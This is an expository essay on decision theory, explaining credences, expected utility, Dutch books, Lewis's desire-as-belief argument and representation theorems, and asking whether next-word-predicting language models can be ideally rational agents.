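# Probability, expected value, and whether language models can be ideally rational agents

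## Beliefs, values and next-word prediction

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The standard theory uses probabilities, which measure how likely things are, and expected values, which measure how good an option is on average, given how likely its possible outcomes are. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work by computing how likely each possible next word is. People also use them to make forecasts, rank options and recommend actions, which are jobs for an agent with beliefs and values. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that next-word prediction can never do those jobs coherently, because "probability cannot be forced into the shape of expected value". Judging that claim requires some probability theory, some decision theory and a rough picture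 of how a language model produces text.

### Probability and expected value

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with credence .6 in rain thinks rain somewhat likelier than not. Credences attach to propositions, meaning claims that can be true or false, and on the usual view a rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three:

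1. Every proposition has a probability between 0 and 1.
2. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has probability 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Under the axioms, the probabilities of "rain" and "no rain" add up to 1 because exactly one of them must be true. Someone with credence .6 in rain must therefore have credence .4 in no rain. Similarly, someone who gives Ann a .2 chance of winning an election and Bob a .3 chance must give "Ann or Bob" exactly .5. Credences that satisfy the axioms are coherent. The axioms put no further limit on the numbers, so credence .01 in rain, under a black sky, is coherent as long as the same person has credence .99 in no rain.

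Expected value needs a second ingredient, a utility, which is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the case of a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is .6. Taking the umbrella means staying dry but carrying it, whatever the weather, and the walker gives that a utility of 5. Leaving it at home means getting wet if it rains (utility 0) or walking dry and unencumbered if it does not (utility 10). To get the expected value of an act, the walker multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that act, and adds up the results:

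- take the umbrella: .6 × 5 + .4 × 5 = 5
- leave the umbrella: .6 × 0 + .4 × 10 = 4

So the walker should take it. If the probability of rain had been below .5, leaving it behind would have had the higher average. Decision theorists usually call this average the expected utility, and the core rule of the standard theory is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

Utilities must reflect how large the gaps between outcomes are relative to one another, as well as how the outcomes rank. Suppose the walker minds getting wet less, and the three outcomes now have utilities of 4 (dry but encumbered), 2 (wet) and 8 (dry and free). Their order has not changed. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, and leaving it has one of .6 × 2 + .4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to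 each, does not change any decision, much as converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change how warm it is.

### Preferences

Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference, so one outcome has a higher utility for an agent than another exactly when the agent prefers the first. Earlier writers took utility to be pleasure or happiness.

An agent weakly prefers A to B if it regards A as at least as good as B. If it also weakly prefers B to A, it is indifferent between them; otherwise, it strictly prefers A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two axioms about these preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity requires that an agent who weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, also weakly prefers A to C. Together they put all the options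 in a single ranking, with ties allowed. Going from this ranking to expected values requires further axioms about preferences between gambles.

Both axioms are open to dispute. Someone may have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and many philosophers hold that rationality does not require one. Such gaps are possible if a preference is a judgement, but if it is only a pattern of choice, as in the "revealed preference" tradition in economics, an agent that has to choose will always reveal a preference. Goldstein infers a language model's preferences from its outputs, and on that interpretation completeness is almost automatic.

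The doubts about transitivity concern options that differ in several respects. A buyer might compare two cars on speed, the faster one with a third on safety, and the third with the first on looks, because a different feature stands out each time. Some philosophers think such preferences can be circular without being irrational. John Broome replies that a fully described option does not get better or worse because of what it is compared with. If the comparison changes what the buyer gets, the description should include that change, and the preferences are then no longer circular.

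### Two ways to lose money

The best-known defence of both sets of axioms, for credences and for preferences, points to the losses that await anyone who breaks them.

For credences, the device is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example in *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its article on Bayesian epistemology. An agent has credence .51 in a proposition S and .51 in not-S. To the agent, a ticket that pays $1 if S is true is worth 51 cents, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if S is false. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one pays out, so the agent loses 2 cents whether or not S is true. If both credences are .49, the bookmaker instead buys the two tickets from the agent for 98 cents and collects $1, so the agent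 again loses 2 cents.

Each ticket's expected value, calculated from the agent's own credences, equals its price. The guaranteed loss appears only when the bets are combined. Mathematicians have proved that if an agent's betting odds violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. They have also proved that no such set exists if the odds obey the axioms, given suitable restrictions on the bets.

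This example doesn't show that incoherent people go broke. They may never meet a clever bookmaker, and they can always decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the bookmaker could even take the opposite side of every bet, which would give them a sure gain. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who founded this line of argument, took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. That seems the better way to read the example, because the two tickets together always pay exactly a dollar, so the agent has priced a dollar at $1.02.

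The counterpart for preferences is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells an example from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955). A dean has offered a candidate contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, but prefers B to C, and A to B, because each brings more prestige for slightly less money. The dean, who is corrupt, charges the candidate $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

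A candidate who knew the dean's plan in advance could see where the trades led and refuse to start. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this simple version, but constructs others that work even on an agent who foresees the whole sequence. The simple version is still relevant to an agent that considers each offer in isolation.

### How a language model picks its words

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words, so "unwell" may split into "un" and "well". A neural network turns the text the model is given, called the context, into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the scores into token probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1.

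Goldstein gives an invented example in which a model assigns probabilities to the word that follows "long explanations of AI are": .4 to "dull", .3 to "fascinating" and .3 to "irrelevant". These are valid probabilities that sum to 1, but they are about text. The .4 is the probability that the next word is "dull", not the probability that long explanations of AI are dull.

The system also needs a rule for choosing an output from the distribution. Under greedy selection, it always outputs the most probable continuation, which in the example is "dull", even though the model assigns a total probability of .6 to other words. Under sampling, it draws the output at random according to the token probabilities, so "dull" appears in about four runs out of ten and each alternative in about three.

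Jurafsky and Martin report that practitioners do not use greedy selection with large models, because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Plain sampling has the opposite problem, because odd words are individually improbable but so numerous that together they appear often enough to spoil the text. The usual remedy is a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution before a word is drawn. A temperature of 1 leaves Goldstein's numbers unchanged, .5 raises the probability of "dull" to about .47, and .1 raises it to about .90. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy selection.

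To write more than one word, the system adds each output to the context and runs the model again. In a conversation, the context includes the user's messages and the model's earlier answers, and both affect what comes next. A new conversation starts without them, so if someone presents the dean's three offers to a model in three separate conversations, the model answers each one with no record of the others.

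A model answers questions with the same loop. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" is in the context, to "Darwin". The loop also produces the model's answer when a user asks whether it would rather have A or B. The selection rule picks that answer using the token probabilities, and no utility is used at that step.

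The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and penalise it more the less probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If "dull" follows a certain phrase 40 per cent of the time, the model's average penalty is lowest when it gives "dull" a probability of exactly .4. A pretrained model is in this sense a pure predictor, whose training pushes it to match the frequencies in human writing.

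Later stages of training change this. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses, then use reinforcement learning or similar methods. Roughly, the model produces answers, people or an automatic check score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may be based on people's preferences between responses or, for problems with a clear right answer, as in mathematics, on whether the answer is correct. Afterwards, a token may have a high probability partly because answers of that sort were rewarded, and not only because such words are common in human text. Goldstein treats this training as irrelevant to his argument because the model still produces a distribution over words and the system still selects from it. He is right about the mechanism, but this leaves open what the probabilities now track.

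### What "ideally rational" means

In this debate, an ideally rational agent is one whose attitudes and choices are coherent. Its credences obey the probability axioms, its preferences obey the axioms of decision theory, and it chooses the act with the highest expected value, calculated from its own credences and utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "minimal account of rationality" because it sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

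The standard is therefore very undemanding in one way, because a coherent agent can be wrong about nearly everything and want awful things. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) warns that an AI system could satisfy every axiom while having terrible beliefs and utilities.

In another way, the standard of ideal rationality is so demanding that no human meets it. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic the person already accepts, so by the rules of probability they should be confident of it at once, but almost nobody is. A system could likewise outdo every living mathematician and still have circular preferences, so showing that it is not ideally rational would not show that it is stupid or useless.

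Schwarz also stresses that the rule of maximising expected value concerns which acts an agent chooses, not how it chooses them. A musician who stopped mid-performance to compute the expected value of every possible next note would play worse, and habit may pick the right notes without any calculation. So the absence of a visible expected-value calculation inside a language model does not settle whether the model follows the rule. Two questions remain. The first is whether having probabilities already gives an agent preferences of the expected-value kind. The second is whether a system that selects its outputs by probability can behave as if it selected them by value.

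## Why a probability is not an expected value

A proposition can have both a probability and an expected value. A voter can ask how likely Ann is to win an election, and also how good it would be if she won. The two numbers follow different mathematical rules. Goldstein traces the trouble with next-word predictors to a structural difference of this kind, between choosing an act for its expected value and choosing the most likely description of an act.

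### Adding and averaging

The comparison is simplest in the version of decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, in which credences and values attach to the same things. Acts count as propositions too, namely ones that the agent can make true, such as "I take the umbrella". Jeffrey's term for the expected value of a proposition is desirability, the average value of the ways in which the proposition could be true. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, give the formula. Take any list of possibilities S₁, S₂ and so on, of which exactly one must be true. Then

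V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × V(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × V(A and S₂) + …

V stands for desirability. P(S | A) is the conditional probability of S given A, which is P(A and S) divided by P(A). If A is "I take the umbrella" and the possibilities are rain and no rain, the formula gives 5, the same expected utility the walker calculated earlier. It also gives a value to propositions that don't describe anyone's act, such as "Ann wins". On the usual interpretation, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. The Jeffrey–Bolker theorem derives both P and a V of this kind from an agent's preferences.

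Suppose the voter gives Ann a .2 chance of winning and Bob a .3 chance, so that "Ann or Bob wins" again has a probability of .5, and values a win for Ann at 10 and a win for Bob at 0. To find the desirability of "Ann or Bob wins", the voter asks how likely each winner is, given that one of them wins. For Ann this is .2/.5 = .4, and for Bob it is .6, so the desirability is .4 × 10 + .6 × 0 = 4. For any two incompatible propositions, the rule is:

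V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

So the probability of "Ann or Bob wins" is the sum of the two candidates' chances, while its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of the two outcomes, weighted by those chances. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) presents adding and averaging as the two basic rules for a rational agent's beliefs and desires. "Ann or Bob wins" is a weaker claim than "Ann wins", so it cannot be less probable, but here it is much less desirable. If both candidates' chances fall by half, to .1 and .15, the probability of "Ann or Bob wins" also falls by half. Its desirability stays at 4, because the average depends only on the ratio between the two chances, which hasn't changed.

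Probability and expected value also differ under negation. The probability that Ann wins determines the probability that she loses, but assigning her victory a value of 10 doesn't determine the value of her defeat, which depends on who would win instead.

The mismatch remains even when both quantities are on the same scale. Dividing the utilities by 10 makes Ann's win worth 1 and Bob's worth 0. "Ann or Bob wins" then has a desirability of .4, but adding the two values would give 1. Or suppose the voter likes both candidates, and each win is worth .8. Then "Ann or Bob wins" is also worth .8, but two incompatible propositions cannot both have a probability of .8.

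The product of probability and desirability is additive. It is .2 × 10 = 2 for Ann's win, .3 × 0 = 0 for Bob's, and .5 × 4 = 2 for "Ann or Bob wins". Desirability is therefore a ratio of two additive quantities, P × V and P. Density is also a ratio of two additive quantities, mass and volume. The masses and volumes of two metal blocks add, but the density of the pair is an average of the two densities. You can't work out an act's desirability from its probability alone, just as you can't work out a block's density from its volume.

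The two quantities also change differently with new evidence. Suppose new polls raise the voter's credence in Ann's victory to .4 and later to .6, but give no information about how her rivals compare with one another. Bob's share of the remaining probability stays the same, so his chance of winning falls.

| P(Ann) | P(Bob) | P(Ann or Bob) | V(Ann or Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | .3 | .5 | 4 |
| .4 | .225 | .625 | 6.4 |
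| .6 | .15 | .75 | 8 |

The probability of "Ann or Bob wins" goes up by .125 each time, while its desirability goes up by 2.4 and then by 1.6. Under polls like these, the probability of any proposition X moves in equal steps, because it equals P(X | Ann wins) × P(Ann wins) + P(X | Ann loses) × P(Ann loses), and the polls change neither conditional probability. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the desirabilities are .4, .64 and .8, which rise in unequal steps. So no proposition, on any subject, has a probability that matches the desirability of "Ann or Bob wins" throughout.

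### Desire as belief

Nobody would seriously suggest that the desirability of Ann's victory is the probability that she will win. It is more tempting to equate it with the probability of a different proposition, that it would be good if she won. David Lewis, in *Desire as Belief* (1988), set out to refute this idea. Lewis was defending a view associated with David Hume, on which desires alone move people to act and beliefs only direct them to what they desire. An opponent might hold that a rational person who believes something to be good must, for that reason, desire it. Lewis expressed this as an equation:

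V(A) = P(A is good)

Desirability here runs from 0 to 1. The equation has to hold for every proposition A. Because it is supposed to be a requirement of rationality, it also has to hold for any credences a rational person might have, including those they form after learning something new. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that someone who thinks value is subjective could read "A is good" as "A will satisfy my desires", and the proof would still apply.

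Lewis's original proof relied on shifts in credence like those in the election table. As Hájek and Pettit describe it, the probability of "A is good" responds to such a shift as a linear function, and the desirability of A responds as a quotient of linear functions. In *Desire as Belief II* (1996), Lewis gave a shorter proof. It assumes that a rational agent who learns E adopts, as the new credence in any X, the old conditional probability P(X | E). Philosophers call this conditionalising on E. The proof has four steps:

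1. Suppose the agent learns A. The equation must still hold, so the desirability of A now equals P(A is good | A).
2. Learning A does not change the desirability of A. Desirability is an average over the ways in which A could be true, and its weights are already probabilities given A.
3. The desirability of A was P(A is good) before and is P(A is good | A) now, so these must be equal. In other words, "A is good" must be independent of A.
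4. The same reasoning applies whatever else the agent has learned, so the independence must survive all further learning. But it does not.

As an example of the last step, suppose a member of a university department has credence .5 that Carol will get a post and credence .5 that it would be good if she did, and treats the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. A well-informed colleague remarks that it will be a pity if Carol does not get the post. This rules out only the combination in which she does not get it and it would not have been good if she had. The other three each rise to 1/3.

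| | It would be good | It would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Carol gets the post | 1/4, then 1/3 | 1/4, then 1/3 |
| Carol does not get it | 1/4, then 1/3 | 1/4, then 0 |

The appointment would be good in two of the three remaining combinations, so "it would be good if Carol got the post" now has probability 2/3. But she gets the post in only two of those combinations, one good and one not, so the probability that her appointment would be good, given that she gets it, is still 1/2. The equation alone now makes her appointment desirable to degree 2/3, while the equation and step 2 together make it desirable to degree 1/2.

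The gap is much larger if both credences start at .1. The colleague's remark then raises the probability that the appointment would be good to about .53, while the conditional probability stays at .1. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) uses news with the opposite effect, that A and "A is good" are not both true. If both credences start at .5, this news lowers the probability of "A is good" to 1/3, but lowers its probability given A to 0. Hájek and Pettit conclude that weakening the thesis from strict equality to near-equality or proportionality would not help.

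### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and Stefánsson reject step 2, which they call Invariance. On Jeffrey's scale, a tautology always has a desirability of 0, because it is never news. Since any proposition B is either true or false, it follows that

P(B) × V(B) + P(not-B) × V(not-B) = 0

Suppose the chance of dying today is .001 and the desirability of dying is −1,000. The desirability of surviving is then about 1. If the chance of dying were one half, the desirability of surviving would be 1,000. Good news is therefore less desirable the more someone expects it, and its desirability is zero once they are certain of it. Jeffrey accepted that people cannot desire what they already believe to be true, a view that Plato attributes to Socrates in the *Symposium*. On this scale, learning A changes the desirability of A, so Lewis's proof fails. However, Stefánsson (2014) observes in *Desires, beliefs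 and conditional desirability* that a thesis in Jeffrey's own book implies Invariance.

Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that a completely specific possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good, so an agent evaluating it can follow that hypothesis and ignore their own opinions. He imagined a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. This world is excellent by its own standard of goodness, and the agent's belief that pain is bad is reflected only in their tiny credence that the world is actual. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a possibility would have to specify even whether it would be good for that possibility itself to be actual. They see no reason why someone who accepts propositions about goodness should also accept propositions that evaluate themselves.

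This is a good reply to Lewis, but it matters less for whether a probability can serve as a value in general. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that Invariance fails because of where Jeffrey puts the zero of the scale, and that the ranking of possible worlds from better to worse need not change. In the umbrella example, the utilities belonged to the outcomes, so getting wet was worth 0 to the walker whatever the forecast. On a scale like that, learning A does not change V(A), so the contradiction comes back.

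Bradley and Stefánsson also have an argument against Lewis's equation that does not involve learning. Suppose two of your friends fall overboard and may drown. You are almost certain that it would be good to save either one, and you find saving both about twice as desirable. By the equation, the probability that it would be good to save both must then be about twice a number that is already close to 1. This is impossible, because a probability cannot exceed 1, however good the outcome is. By the same reasoning, if six friends were in the water, the probability that it would be good to save a particular one could be at most 1/6.

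Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a thesis that avoids this problem. Broome drops the equation and holds that a rational person desires things to a degree equal to their expected goodness. If saving one friend is certain to be good to degree .4 and saving both to degree .8, those are their desirabilities, and no probability has to exceed 1. Broome argues that both Humeans and their opponents should accept this thesis, which is consistent with decision theory. But the degrees of goodness are a second set of numbers, separate from the probabilities, so the thesis does not turn a probability into a value.

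Bradley and List keep the equation and Invariance, but deny that the independence in step 4 must fail. In their model, each possible world has a factual part and an evaluative part, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the two parts. Learning a purely factual proposition therefore never changes the probability of a purely evaluative one, but the colleague's remark about Carol mixes fact and value. Bradley and List think Invariance is implausible in such cases anyway, because people may want the standards of value to suit what is likely to happen. A decathlete who is a poor sprinter and a good high-jumper would like athletic merit to depend more on jumping, but might want the opposite if they learned they would do well in the 100 metres.

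The model is consistent, but it cannot cover every factual proposition. The polls about Ann are purely factual news, and they raised the desirability of "Ann or Bob wins" from 4 to 8. In Bradley and List's model, such news would leave the probability of every purely evaluative proposition unchanged, so none of those probabilities could rise with the desirability. Bradley and List find the equation least objectionable when it is restricted to completely specific factual propositions, and they allow that desirability and probability may differ for others. With that restriction, the value of a fully described outcome can be the probability that the outcome is good. But an act usually has several possible outcomes, so its value must still be an average over them.

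Hájek and Pettit question the proof's assumption that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. On some theories of ethics, "A is good" means roughly "I approve of A", so it expresses different propositions for different people, and perhaps for the same person as their attitudes change. If the proposition changes when the agent learns something, the proof shows only that V(A) then differs from the probability of the proposition that "A is good" expressed before.

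Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, since for almost any credences and values there will be some proposition whose probability happens to equal V(A). Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply works even if it is easy, and that some ethical theories give a principled reason for the proposition to change with the credences. A consequentialist might say that the right act for a person is the one with the best expected results by that person's own credences, so what counts as "right" changes when the credences do.

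This may rescue the opponents of Hume, but most of the distinction between probability and expected value remains. In the election example, the rescaled desirabilities of .4, .64 and .8 may each be the probability of some proposition, but it cannot be the same proposition every time. Someone would have to know the values already to pick out a suitable proposition at each stage, because the probabilities alone don't show which one to look at. Bradley and Stefánsson similarly conclude that versions of the thesis with many levels of goodness are consistent with decision theory as long as the content of the propositions about value can change.

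Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest two other ways to avoid the refutation. The first is to adopt a version of causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by what an act would bring about and ignores what the act is merely evidence for. But Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the example of the drowning friends refutes the simple causal versions as well. The second is to say that the refutation applies only to extremely idealised agents, but this doesn't help in a debate about ideal rationality.

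### Desirability as a conditional probability

Lewis's proof does not refute the related equation V(A) = P(A is good | A), which says that desire matches a conditional belief. In the 1996 paper, Lewis split the thesis into this equation and the claim that "A is good" is independent of A. The independence claim is the one that fails when the agent learns more. In the example of Carol, the conditional probability was 1/2 both before and after the colleague's remark.

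A conditional probability also has the same mathematical form as desirability. P(G | A) = P(A and G)/P(A) is a ratio of two additive quantities, and it averages in the same way. Let G be the proposition "things turn out well", and suppose Ann's victory would guarantee G and Bob's would rule it out. The probability of G given that Ann or Bob wins is then .2/.5 = .4 at first, and the polls raise it to .64 and then to .8. These values equal the rescaled desirabilities that the probability of a single proposition could not match.

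So far this works only if every outcome is simply good or bad. To allow for outcomes in between, Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, introduce a random benchmark. The simplest version rescales utilities so that the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has 1, then picks a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, independently of the act and its outcome. The act succeeds if the utility of its outcome is at least as high as that number. An act whose outcome has utility .8 therefore succeeds with probability .8.

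Now take an act that leads to one or the other of these outcomes at even odds. Its probability of success is .5 × .8 + .5 × .2 = .5, and the same calculation gives its expected utility. In general, an act's probability of success is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the probability that the outcome succeeds. That second probability is the outcome's utility, so the sum is the act's expected utility. On this scale, the walker's utilities of 0, 5 and 10 become 0, .5 and 1. Taking the umbrella succeeds with probability .5 and leaving it with probability .4, so the walker should take it, as before.

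Castagnoli and Li Calzi apply the benchmark directly to prizes such as sums of money. A utility function that rises from 0 for the smallest prize to 1 for the largest has the same mathematical form as a list of the chances that each prize meets an unknown target. If prizes range from £0 to £100 and someone's utility for £50 is .8, then £50 can be read as having a .8 chance of meeting the target. A coin toss between £0 and £100 has only a .5 chance, so they prefer a certain £50. Economists would call this person risk-averse, which on the target reading means they think a fairly small sum will probably be enough.

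Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the result to Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard foundation for expected utility with subjective probabilities. They prove that if an agent obeys the axioms, its choices cannot show whether it is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. They also point out that decision theorists already use probabilities to measure utilities. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of .5 if the walker is indifferent between carrying it and taking a gamble with a .5 chance of the best outcome and a .5 chance of the worst.

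An agent need not have a target in mind, though some do, such as a firm that has to guess what its customers require. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer several interpretations of the target, including an uncertain threshold for avoiding ruin and what a person in the agent's position could fairly expect, but admit that none is completely convincing. The equivalence is mathematical, so it holds even if no interpretation fits.

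It does require the target to be independent of the acts. Bordley and LiCalzi illustrate this with investments under high and low inflation. Suppose inflation is equally likely to be 0 or 5 per cent, and an investor needs a return 3 percentage points above it. One fund returns 5 per cent if inflation is low and nothing if it is high, and another does the reverse. Each fund returns 5 per cent or nothing at even odds, so any utility function over those returns ranks them as equal. But the target is 3 per cent when inflation is low and 8 per cent when it is high, so the first fund meets it half the time and the second never does. Bordley and LiCalzi propose stating both the returns and the target after inflation, which can restore independence. The same problem arises if the target adapts to the option, as when someone expects more from a promising job than from a dull one. Both jobs could then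 have the same chance of meeting expectations, although one is better.

The probability that equals an act's expected utility is the probability of success given the act, which does not depend on how likely the agent is to perform the act. Suppose an observer thinks the walker will take an umbrella with probability .6 and go without one with probability .4. The observer then learns that the walker owns two equally good umbrellas, one black and one blue, and is equally likely to take either. Taking the black umbrella and taking the blue one now have a probability of .3 each, so going without is the most likely of the three acts. But the expected utility of taking either umbrella is still 5, and that of going without is still 4.

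The same is true of descriptions of acts. If a system splits a probability of .6 equally between the sentences "take the umbrella" and "bring your umbrella", then "leave it at home", at .4, is the most likely sentence, even though it gives worse advice. Neither the probability of an act nor the probability of a sentence describing it can generally be used as the act's expected value. The best act in a particular set of options may still be the most likely one, as it was when the observer had only two options. A system that uses only probabilities can also rank acts by expected utility if it has the probability of success given each act, with success defined by the agent's values.

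## What the representation theorems prove

To define success by an agent's values, we need numbers for those values. Decision theorists usually derive them from the agent's preferences using a representation theorem. Such a theorem states that if an agent meets a list of conditions, it can be described, using some set of numbers, as maximising a certain quantity. Often the converse also holds, so an agent that breaks any of the conditions can't be described this way.

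The simplest theorem concerns rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that, for a finite set of options, preferences are complete and transitive if and only if someone could number the options so that a preferred option always has a higher number. These numbers give only the order of the options, whereas expected utilities also depend on the sizes of the gaps between the numbers, as in the umbrella example.

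### Stated probabilities

Bruno de Finetti's theorem is about probabilities alone. It starts from a list of propositions and the probability an agent states for each. As Andrews sets it out, nobody can make a Dutch book against the stated probabilities if and only if they extend to a probability measure, meaning that every other proposition built from those on the list could also be given a probability without breaking the axioms.

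Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of .7 to rain in Boston tomorrow, .7 to rain in New York and .3 to rain in both. Any two of these numbers are compatible, but together they imply that the probability of rain in at least one of the cities is .7 + .7 − .3 = 1.1, which is impossible. A bookmaker can exploit this with tickets that each pay $1 if the rain they name occurs. The bookmaker sells the forecaster the Boston ticket and the New York ticket for 70 cents each and buys the ticket on both for 30 cents, which brings in $1.10. If it rains in only one city, the bookmaker pays out $1. If it rains in both, the bookmaker pays out $2 and gets $1 back. If it rains in neither, nobody pays anything. The forecaster therefore loses at least 10 cents. Probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 would prevent this.

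Coherent probabilities protect an agent from a guaranteed loss. As in the earlier Dutch book, each bet has an expected value of zero by the agent's own credences. If these credences all come from one probability measure, several such bets together also have an expected value of zero. They therefore cannot lose money in every possible case, because a total that was always negative would have a negative expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this half of the result to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955 for finite sets of bets.

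De Finetti's theorem yields credences but no utilities. The bets are for money, on the assumption that each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent. A farmer hoping for rain and a couple planning an outdoor wedding can both give rain a probability of .7. Asking them for the probability of thunder or a flood will not reveal which of them wants it to rain.

### Lotteries with known probabilities

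In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and derived the utilities. The options they considered were lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities and can have other lotteries as prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added two axioms to completeness and transitivity.

The continuity axiom requires that if an agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people think this fails when A is death, because no chance of dying would be worth taking for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny risk of death.

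The second is independence. If an agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a lottery that gives some chance of A and otherwise C to one that gives the same chance of B and otherwise C. The lotteries differ only in whether they offer A or B, so only the agent's preference between A and B should affect the choice. Likewise, if the agent is indifferent between A and B, it must be indifferent between the two lotteries. Independence has many critics, and many people violate it in an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

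Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries obey the four axioms if and only if the agent can be described as maximising expected utility. The proof assigns each outcome a utility by comparing it with the best and worst outcomes. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

1. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. By continuity, some lottery between these two is exactly as good as Bangkok. If it is the one with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, give Bangkok a utility of 3/4.
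2. Now take a lottery M, with a .4 chance of Bangkok, a .3 chance of Cardiff and a .3 chance of Amsterdam. By independence, the traveller does not mind if the organiser replaces Bangkok with the lottery from step 1.
3. M now leads only to Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is .3 + .4 × 3/4 = .6. This is also the expected utility of the original M, which is .4 × 3/4 + .3 × 1 + .3 × 0 = .6.
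4. Do the same with a lottery N, which has a .9 chance of Bangkok and a .1 chance of Amsterdam. The chance of Cardiff is now .9 × 3/4 = .675, which is again the expected utility.
5. After the replacements, M and N share a .6 chance of Cardiff and a .325 chance of Amsterdam. They differ only in the remaining .075, which goes to Cardiff in N and to Amsterdam in M. By independence, the traveller prefers N.

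The same steps work for any two lotteries, so the traveller always prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Step 3 also assumes that the traveller cares only about the final probabilities, not how many draws it takes to reach them. The other half of the theorem is easier, because anyone who ranks lotteries by the average of fixed utilities automatically obeys all four axioms.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam had a utility of 1 and Cardiff a utility of 5, Bangkok would need a utility of 4, three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Expected Utility* includes a proof that any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only in their scale and zero point, unless the agent is indifferent between all the options. Gaps can therefore be compared, and the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff on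 both scales. But it is meaningless to ask how many times better Cardiff is than Bangkok, because the answer is 4/3 on one scale and 5/4 on the other. The numbers also don't show whether this traveller cares more about holidays than someone else with the same utilities.

The probabilities alone do not determine the utilities. A second traveller might agree about the probabilities in M and N but think Bangkok only as good as a 1/10 chance of Cardiff. For this traveller, M has an expected utility of .34 and N has an expected utility of .09, so M is the better lottery.

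### Credences and utilities from choices

Few options in ordinary life come with known probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit must rely on her own beliefs about the weather, so her choice depends on both her credences and her utilities. This makes it hard for an observer to tell how much each contributed. Someone who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may just hate getting wet.

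Frank Ramsey sketched a solution in 1926, and Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem*, reconstructs it. It begins with a proposition whose truth makes no difference to the agent, such as that there is a dust storm on Mars. Suppose someone would like sun tomorrow more than snow, but is indifferent between these two prospects:

- sun if there is a dust storm on Mars, and snow if there is not
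- snow if there is a dust storm on Mars, and sun if there is not

Someone who thought a storm more likely than not would prefer the first prospect, and someone who thought it less likely than not would prefer the second. The agent's credence in the storm must therefore be .5.

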